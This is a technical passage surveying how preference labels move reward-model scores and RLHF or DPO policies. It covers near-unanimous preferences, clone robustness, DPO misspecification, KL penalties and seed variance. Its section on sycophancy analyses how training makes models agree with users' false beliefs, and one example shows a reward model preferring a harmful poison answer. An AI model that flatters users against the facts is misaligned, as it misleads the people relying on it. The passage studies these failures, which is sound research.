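The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises as the scores leave their best fit, and its inverse applies to score vectors that sum to zero. A comparison moves the scores a lot if the model gave its outcome a low probability, or if the loss is so flat that the other data barely constrain the scores. This is another form of the covariance formula for case weights, because with plenty of data the posterior for $\theta$ is roughly normal with covariance $H^{-1}$, and the log-likelihood of comparison $t$ has slope $(1-p_t)x_t$. Statisticians call the same derivative an influence function.

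For two responses and $n$ comparisons, of which a share $p$ favour the first, the curvature is $np(1-p)$. One more win raises the gap by about $1/(np)$, and one more loss lowers it by about $1/(n(1-p))$. Reversing a label removes a win and adds a loss, which lowers the gap by about $1/(np(1-p))$. The exact changes for a hundred comparisons are:

| Split before | Split after one flip | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
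|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 49 : 51 | 0.000 | −0.040 | 0.040 |
| 60 : 40 | 59 : 41 | 0.405 | 0.364 | 0.041 |
| 90 : 10 | 89 : 11 | 2.197 | 2.091 | 0.106 |
| 99 : 1 | 98 : 2 | 4.595 | 3.892 | 0.703 |

The derivative predicts 1.01 for the last row, which is over 40% too high, because the curvature nearly doubles when a second dissenter appears. Flipping the lone dissenter instead makes the split 100 to 0. A larger gap then always fits the data better, as with the five poetry comparisons earlier, so the gap's size depends mostly on the developer's settings, such as the penalty on large scores or the length of training.

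The predicted probability for the pair itself moves by one percentage point in every row. A large change in the gap can still be harmful because the same scores also determine predictions for pairs nobody has compared.

### Near-unanimous preferences

Suppose annotators compare two acceptable answers, A and B, only with a dangerous answer, C. The gap between A and B is then the gap from A to C plus the gap from C to B. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, use this to express one preference probability in terms of two others:

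$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\;p_{CB}}}$$

Its rate of change simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}$$

The denominator approaches zero as A comes closer to beating C every time. If B also beats C almost every time, $p_{AB}$ stays away from 0 and 1, so the numerator does not shrink and the rate has no upper limit.

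In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. The formula gives $p_{AB} = 0.67$ and a rate of change of 22. Two training runs then miss the 99% figure by 1% in opposite directions, learning 0.9999 and 0.9801. For the first run the formula gives $p_{AB} = 0.995$, although the paper prints 0.96. For the second it gives 0.50, as the paper reports. The correct figure makes their point slightly stronger, because the gap between the two models is wider than the paper shows.

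Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801 correspond to odds of about 10,000 to 1 and 49 to 1, a gap of 5.3 on the log-odds scale used for scores. Their closeness as probabilities still matters because annotators supply labels, and each changed label shifts the share of comparisons a response wins. If A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 98 of 100, flipping one of A's wins makes their records equal and moves the predicted probability that A beats B from 0.67 to 0.50. A hundred comparisons also cannot distinguish a dissent rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 200, since both will often produce no dissenters.

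A different link between scores and choices would not help. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate can exceed any bound in every model where the preference depends on the score difference through a smooth, symmetric curve that increases from 0 to 1. In their view, a developer can either represent near-unanimous preferences faithfully and accept the instability, or deliberately weaken those preferences. They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, because the region of high sensitivity has a smaller area for rankings than for pairs. That comparison is hard to interpret, since one area is measured in probabilities of pairs and the other in probabilities of whole rankings.

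How much this matters depends on how often preferences are extreme. By their area formula, if $p_{AC}$ and $p_{CB}$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in only 0.3%. Real reward models' predictions are not spread evenly. On 8,552 test pairs from a public dataset of conversations, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia gave the preferred response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, compared with 2% for a much smaller model from the OpenAssistant project. These figures are based on the models' predictions, not measured agreement among annotators, so the difference may partly reflect how confident each model is.

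Xu and Kankanhalli also constructed an example with the Nvidia model. A user asks which poison would make someone ill without killing them. The preferred response asks why the user wants to know, and the rejected one gives long instructions. Adding "I'm not sure I want to tell you" to the preferred response lowered its probability of beating the instructions only from 0.9993 to 0.9820. But against a shortened harmful answer that mentions poisonous herbs, the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.44, so the model now scored the harmful answer higher. No training data changed here. The example mainly shows that probabilities near 1 can hide large differences in score, such as the 3.3 points the response lost when the sentence was added.

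To test whether training data can have such effects, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no comparison involved both the first and the third. The researchers trained three models per dataset and asked each one 200 times to choose between the first and third animals. The models' preference swung from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the preference changed roughly in proportion to the data. A second model, Zephyr-7B, also showed large swings.

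These runs support the general pattern better than the formula. With the first share at 99%, the formula predicts most of the rise between the first two settings, where the preference for the first animal over the third should go from 0 to 0.84. Some of the observed swings fell outside the predicted regions, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that this was due to optimisation difficulties and the models' existing preferences about animals.

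### Which responses annotators see

The scores also depend on which responses annotators compare, unless a single set of Bradley–Terry scores describes everyone's choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews the classical result that, when such a set exists, fitting recovers it as data accumulate. The number of comparisons per pair then affects only how precise the estimates are. When no such set exists, the fitted scores are a compromise among the choices in the data.

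Munos and colleagues prove that if the compared responses are sampled from some policy and data is unlimited, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against that policy's responses. The scores may still imply the wrong win rate for individual pairs. Whenever they do, sampling the same set of possible responses in some other proportions would lead to different score gaps.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of annotators rank response a above b above c, 30% rank c above a above b, and 30% rank b above c above a. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, but together they prefer a to b (64%), b to c (64%) and c to a (55%), a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. If all pairs are equally common, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself, the average win rates are 53% for a, 50% for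 b and 47% for c. The scores fitted without a penalty on their size are about 0.12 for a, 0 for b and −0.12 for c.

If an exact copy of c is added to the pool, a and b are each compared with c more often. This helps b, which does well against c, and hurts a, which does badly. The average win rates become 51% for a and 53% for b, and b takes the lead by about 0.10. Sampling c twice as often would have the same effect.

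Language models often write several similar answers to the same prompt, and these near-copies are harder to find and merge than exact copies. Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount when that response is similar enough to an existing one. The standard method, with a penalty on large scores, is not robust in this sense. It ranks responses by average win rate, so it resembles the Borda count, a voting rule long known to be vulnerable to duplicate candidates.

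As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. For three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9,1), close to the third, gives the new response a weight of 0.395 and reduces the third's to 0.025, while the other two weights barely change. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. They prove that this method is robust, provided that annotators value similar responses similarly and that the dataset records the true preference shares for every pair.

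They tested it on the request "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and also played three types of annotator whose tastes formed the same circle as above. A second dataset added descriptions of restaurants that were near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model was a small neural network that took numerical summaries of the texts as input. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art in the second, as the theory predicts. With the weights, the averages hardly changed between the datasets. Procaccia and colleagues constructed this case to show the problem and do not claim to know how common it is. Ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably mix the topics. The weights also depend on how similarity is measured and which responses are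 considered possible, although a second definition of the possible responses gave similar results.

Munos and colleagues would replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads both responses and predicts which one a random person would prefer, so it can represent circular preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for a pair is the true share of people who prefer each response, whatever else annotators compared. With limited data, it would still be less accurate for rarely sampled kinds of response. The difference between the two models matters most when developers repeat the whole process, because each newly trained policy writes different responses. A reward model fitted to the old responses then no longer matches the new ones. Munos and colleagues argue that it must be relearned completely, whereas a preference model can keep what it has learned.

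### Pair counts in DPO

DPO has an additional reason to depend on pair counts, which applies even if every annotator follows the same Bradley–Terry scores. It can learn only rewards that correspond to some setting of the policy's parameters. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that, with unlimited data, DPO selects from these the reward $r$ that minimises

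$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

where $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $p_r$ the one implied by $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ the number of times annotators compared the two responses. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest.

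Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely, and can favour response 1 over response 3 only by making response 2 less likely. If most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the labels correctly favour response 1, and DPO raises $\theta$. This makes response 2 less likely and lowers the average true reward below its starting value.

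In the example, with a penalty strength of 1 and equal counts for all pairs, the probability of the best response rises from 33% to 48%. If annotators compare responses 1 and 3 ten times as often as either other pair, it falls from 33% to 21%. The rise becomes a fall when that pair makes up about 65% of the data. Near this point the policy hardly changes, so shifting a few comparisons reverses the direction of a very small change but does not by itself produce a large one.

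Ordinary two-stage training would raise the average reward here if its reward model had learned the true rewards, but that is a lot to assume, because a reward model is also limited in what it can express. A one-parameter policy is far more constrained than a language model, although Gopalan and colleagues point out that even a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses.

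Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of every response in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty restricts them to adjustments that would not, to a first approximation, change which policy is best. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. This large improvement is only indirect evidence that AuxDPO makes a language model less sensitive to pair counts, because the researchers did not vary those counts in the language-model experiments.

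### Neural reward models

A neural reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the score gap in comparison $t$ with respect to those parameters. At a well-defined minimum of the loss, the effect of that comparison's weight on the score gap for another pair $z$ is

$$(1-p_t)\; g_z^\top H^{-1} g_t$$

where $H$ is now the curvature with respect to the parameters. The residual plays the same role as before. The remaining factor measures how strongly the two gaps depend on the same parameters, and through it a judgement about a cover letter can carry over to a business plan. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one consequence: if most preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the reward model may reward detail or politeness everywhere, even where it is irrelevant.

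Sharing can also make individual labels less influential. For example, a reward model might distinguish only between blunt and flattering feedback. Annotators prefer blunt feedback in 99 of 100 comparisons about cover letters and in 50 of 100 about poems. The model has to use one reward gap for both, $\log(149/51) = 1.07$. Reversing one of the 99 blunt labels lowers this gap by 0.03, whereas a separate gap for cover letters would fall by 0.70. However, the shared gap is too small for cover letters and too large for poems, and it depends on how many comparisons there are of each. With three times as many comparisons about cover letters, still split 99 to 1, the gap rises to 1.88 for poems as well, even though annotators are still evenly divided on poems.

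Real reward models lie between these extremes, because they can partly distinguish cover letters from poems. The arithmetic of near-unanimous preferences applies exactly to all of them, since they give each response a single score and compare responses by subtraction. Predicting how far a changed label moves those scores is much harder. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so there is no observed split of 99 to 1, and the model's estimate of how strongly people agree comes from comparisons that it treats as similar. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network may have many minima, so the derivative is at best an approximation of the effect of retraining.

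## How a changed reward moves behaviour

A changed label affects behaviour only to the extent that the policy responds to the resulting change in reward scores. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how much an ideally trained policy would respond and then examine how real training differs.

### The trained policy as a posterior

For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

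$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves this by attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

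The log-ratio therefore equals $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant shared by all responses. Taking exponentials and rescaling yields

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum.

This is Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this way of approximating a posterior variational inference.

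The posterior here is a distribution over answers, whereas the posterior over scores in the previous section describes uncertainty about the reward. More comparisons narrow the posterior over scores but leave the penalty strength $\beta$ unchanged. In the log of $\pi^*$, the reward is multiplied by $1/\beta$, just as the fit to the data is multiplied by the number of observations $n$ in the log of an ordinary posterior. An error in the reward therefore affects the policy as an error in the likelihood would affect a posterior based on $1/\beta$ observations. A small $\beta$ narrows the policy's distribution over answers, as a large sample narrows an ordinary posterior.

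### How fast a trait responds

Suppose a change in the preference data adds a small multiple $t$ of some function $h(y)$ to the reward. This adds $t\,h/\beta$ to the log of prior times likelihood, so the covariance formula for Bayesian sensitivity applies directly. For any trait $g$, such as 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, h)$$

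The covariance is over answers that the trained policy gives. A trait becomes more common if the change favours answers that have it over answers that lack it.

If 100 comparisons split evenly between a blunt and a flattering answer, reversing one blunt label lowers the blunt answer's reward lead from 0 to −0.040. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the covariance in the formula is the variance of whether the model answers bluntly, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula therefore predicts that the share of blunt answers will fall by $0.25 \times 0.040 / 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. The exact calculation gives a fall from 50% to 40.1%.

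Such a shift can be hard to see in the training objective, because near a tie behaviour can change a lot with almost no loss of reward. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that when a policy is optimal for a slightly wrong reward, its objective under the true reward falls short of the best achievable value by exactly $\beta$ times the divergence between that policy and the one optimal for the true reward. If the two answers are truly equally good, the shortfall here is $0.1 \times 0.020 = 0.002$ units of reward.

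### Two responses and the majority

If a share $s$ of annotators prefers the blunt answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of $\log(s/(1-s))$. With an even reference model, the trained policy's odds of giving the blunt answer are

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Annotators preferring blunt | Policy share, β = 1 | Policy share, β = 0.1 | Policy share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
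| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the annotators' shares. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate the majority, so that near an even split, a shift of one percentage point among annotators moves the policy by about $1/\beta$ points. Once the majority is clear, further shifts have little effect. If 80% prefer the blunt answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives it 99.9999% of the time, and another annotator changing sides makes no visible difference. The policy is therefore most sensitive where annotators are evenly divided, even though the fitted scores are most sensitive where annotators almost all agree.

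Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that this over-representation occurs in both reward-model training and DPO. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, however, so the same $\beta$ gives a different power if a developer rescales the scores before training the policy.

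In their diagnosis, the penalty does two jobs with one dial. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model, which keeps answers plausible to the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

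The exponent on the preference share becomes $1/\alpha$. With an even reference model, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives proportional representation, however weak the pull towards the reference model. Near a tie, a one-point change in the preference share then changes the probability of the model giving that response by only one point, instead of $1/\beta$ points.

In experiments with Mistral-7B, a small open model, the method gave more varied answers than DPO. The best results came from settings between the usual exaggeration of majority preferences and full proportionality, and quality fell at the most varied settings. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used for the experiments, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Exaggerating the majority preference filters out dissent that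 is mostly error, but it suppresses minority views when the dissent reflects different preferences.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this theory to the habit of agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies. Their $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so it equals $1/\beta$ in the notation used so far. In that notation, their first theorem gives the total change from the reference model to the optimal policy:

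$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

Unlike the derivative, this is exact for changes of any size. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it simplifies to

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of the reference model's answers with the trait, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ is the average among the others. Training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If the penalty is strong, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards: sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

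With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can decide whether training makes agreement more or less common. In a construction by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for a rare few that score much higher. If 5% of corrections score 3 and the reference model agrees half the time, training at $\beta = 1$ raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 58%. At $\beta = 0.5$, training lowers the share to 26%, because the high-scoring corrections now outweigh the agreeing answers. A change in the data that affects only the reward model's scores for those few corrections could therefore reverse the effect of training.

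The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer the agreeing answer in these comparisons. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth, which endorse something outrageous, win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.02. If the outrageous answers won 3% of the time instead, the average would be +0.02, and training with a strong penalty would increase agreement instead of reducing it. When the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, the average log-odds and the reward gap can even have opposite signs. In one example, annotators' average log-odds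 favour agreement by 0.32, while the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions with a misleading hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models of between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so part of the gap may come from the reward models giving higher scores to encouraging prose.

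They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They drew $N$ answers to each prompt from a model without preference training and kept the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-$N$, optimises more strongly as $N$ grows. As predicted, sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but this comparison pools all prompts, so it is weaker evidence for the theory. The measured rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but whether sycophancy rises or falls overall depends on the size of the gaps as well as their signs.

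The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user is wrong. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, one lies closest to the ordinary trained policy, and Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

produces it. In the example above with $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 0.33 returns the agreeing share to 50%. The researchers did not test this minimal correction in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy that trains against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

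### When the penalty is weak

Without any penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They blame the objective, which counts any probability on second-best answers against the policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as merely opposing a pressure built into maximising average reward. A small penalty does little to oppose it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that correctly optimising the penalised objective should reduce variety, because its target distribution is itself highly concentrated.

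Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when two actions tie for best, any rule that picks a single best action is discontinuous in the reward. An arbitrarily small increase in the other action's reward makes the policy switch to it completely. Splitting the probability evenly among the tied actions does not remove the discontinuity. With $m$ tied actions, an equally small change moves all the probability to one of them, a jump of $(m-1)/m$ in total variation. The best achievable value changes only in proportion to the change in reward. Ties and near-ties are common in language because many phrasings of an answer are equally good.

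Regularisation turns the cliff into a slope. Xu shows that with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, changing every reward by at most $\delta$ moves the policy by at most $\delta/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$ in total variation, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If one treats a whole response as a single action, the discount drops out, and the same argument for the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives a limit of

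$$\frac{\delta}{2\beta}$$

In the example of one reversed label, each score moves by 0.02, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 10 percentage points and the policy moves by 9.9. At $\beta = 0.01$ the limit is 100 points, and the same label cuts the share of blunt answers from 50% to 2%, even though the policy is still a continuous function of the scores.

Xu also looked for such jumps in practice, training a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model shifted results across safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Both results fit the theory, but each comes from comparing single models. Xu points out that random sampling during training can make runs diverge when several policies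 are nearly tied, so some of the differences might have appeared even if nothing had been changed.

In DPO, the penalty can fail to keep the policy close to the reference model even when $\beta$ is large. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to unanimous labels. DPO fits $\beta$ times a log-ratio to the log-odds of the recorded preference. If everyone prefers the chosen response, the log-odds are infinite, so the log-ratio must be too, whatever the value of $\beta$. The best fit then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however probable it was under the reference model. Most pairs have a single label and are therefore unanimous. A separate reward model usually reduces the problem, because its scores stay finite in practice and $\beta$ then limits how far the policy moves.

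Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the log-ratio a finite target. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) writes its loss as

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected response under the policy, minus the same quantity under the reference model. On a unanimous pair with an even reference model, IPO gives the chosen response a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, while the DPO optimum is 100% at both.

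DPO and IPO also respond differently to a changed label. If a share $s$ of labels prefers the first response, the IPO optimum is $h = (2s-1)/(2\beta)$, which is linear in $s$. At $\beta = 0.1$, reversing one label in a hundred therefore always moves $h$ by 0.1. Under DPO, the same reversal moves $h$ by 0.4 near an even split and by 7.0 when the split goes from 99–1 to 98–2. The larger movement barely changes the probabilities for that pair, since the preferred response keeps practically all the probability, but it can still affect other prompts that depend on the same parameters.

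### Where real training departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that goes wrong because the target distribution poorly describes what people want and training that goes wrong because the algorithm poorly approximates a good target. The covariance formula concerns the target distribution. Fan likewise notes that PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes for the penalised objective and may not reach its optimum.

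Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum, which has roughly the same effect as a larger $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, under idealised learning dynamics, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with time. If the slope is the difference in their rewards, then training for time $t$ without a penalty gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{t r}$, which is the optimum for a penalty with $\beta = 1/t$.

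Some older measurements fit this account. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which average reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model. They say the Bayesian view has yet to explain this, but it follows if rewards under the reference model are approximately normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal policy then gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ in average reward at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. A training run would pass close to the optimal policies for smaller and smaller $\beta$, so the policy would become more sensitive to the reward as training went on.

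A more serious complication is that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, while the formula treats each prompt separately. The formula therefore predicts that changing the reward for cover letters has no effect on answers about mathematics. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with DPO or IPO on a dataset of general conversations did significantly worse on tests of common sense and mathematics that had little to do with those conversations. A variant with an additional penalty for moving away from the reference model kept its performance. These experiments show that preference training can affect performance on unrelated tasks, but not how large the effect of a small change in the preferences would be.

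A model with limited capacity may also be unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal policy keeps the full variety of the reference model's valid answers. If the model cannot represent that distribution, the pressure for validity favours policies that concentrate on a few safe answers, so a weak penalty reduces variety even though the ideal policy would preserve it. DPO has a related problem with responses missing from the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which a restricted model wrongly extrapolates high rewards to such responses, which makes the preferred responses in the dataset less likely than before training.

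In theory, rare traits should be the most stable, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model almost never shows a trait. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification. This holds for modest reward gaps. If one answer in 10,000 has the trait and those answers score 0.2 higher than the rest, then at $\beta = 0.1$ their odds rise about sevenfold and they make up 0.07% of answers. With a gap of 1, the odds rise 22,000-fold and the trait appears in 69% of answers. In practice, reinforcement learning would struggle to reach that level, because it can reinforce only answers that the policy samples. If the reference model gave one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, about three answers would show the trait.

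DPO learns from stored pairs, so it can reinforce a trait the policy has never produced. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also points out that DPO's implied reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small. A trait's rarity under the reference model therefore protects less against a few changed pairs in DPO than in training where the policy samples its own answers.

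## How much models vary when the preference data stay the same

Two models trained on identical preference data still differ, because training involves random choices. These include the starting values of new parameters, the order of the comparisons and, in reinforcement learning, the responses that the policy samples. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives this sampling as a possible reason why GRPO runs diverge. A number called the random seed determines these choices. If a researcher reverses 1% of the labels and the model becomes three points more sycophantic, that is weak evidence that the reversed labels caused the change, unless models trained on the original labels with different seeds typically differ by less than three points.

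### Same accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made an early measurement of this variation in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

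The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. At the largest size, they picked the preferred summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more when choosing the best of $N$ newly generated summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same summary.

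| Candidate summaries | Same pretrained copy | Different pretrained copies | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Agreement falls partly because the best few of 64 summaries usually have closer scores than two random ones, so a smaller disagreement between reward models changes which summary ranks first. Reward models also gave their own choices higher scores than other reward models did. With 64 candidates, selection raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 when measured with the selecting model, but only to 2.35 when measured with models from other pretrained copies. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the selecting model.

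These differences also affected the policies. As reinforcement learning progressed, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretrained copies. Eisenstein and colleagues call the reward models underspecified, meaning that the preference data do not determine how they score unfamiliar responses.

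Later work found similar disagreement among newer models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. The models' scores for a given preferred response had variances between 3 and 14, with an average above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and raising one response's score by 2 points is enough to turn an even preference into an 88% one. The gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the models did not differ only by a constant added to all their scores.

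However, the ten models shared a single frozen copy of Gemma-2B and differed only in the final layer, which produces the score. All ten layers apparently trained on the same batches, so their disagreement probably came mostly from differences in their random starting values that remained after half a pass through the data.

Banerjee and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small older language model, 80 times with PPO, using the average of the ten scores as the reward. A larger reward model scored 29% of the resulting policies lower than the original GPT-2. With a stronger penalty on responses where the ten models disagreed, 5% scored lower.

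Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured seed variation to judge which differences between preference datasets were meaningful. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on a public preference dataset with five seeds. After DPO, the model's average score on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds. Five runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.004, so small computational differences between runs, such as rounding, could account for all the variation.

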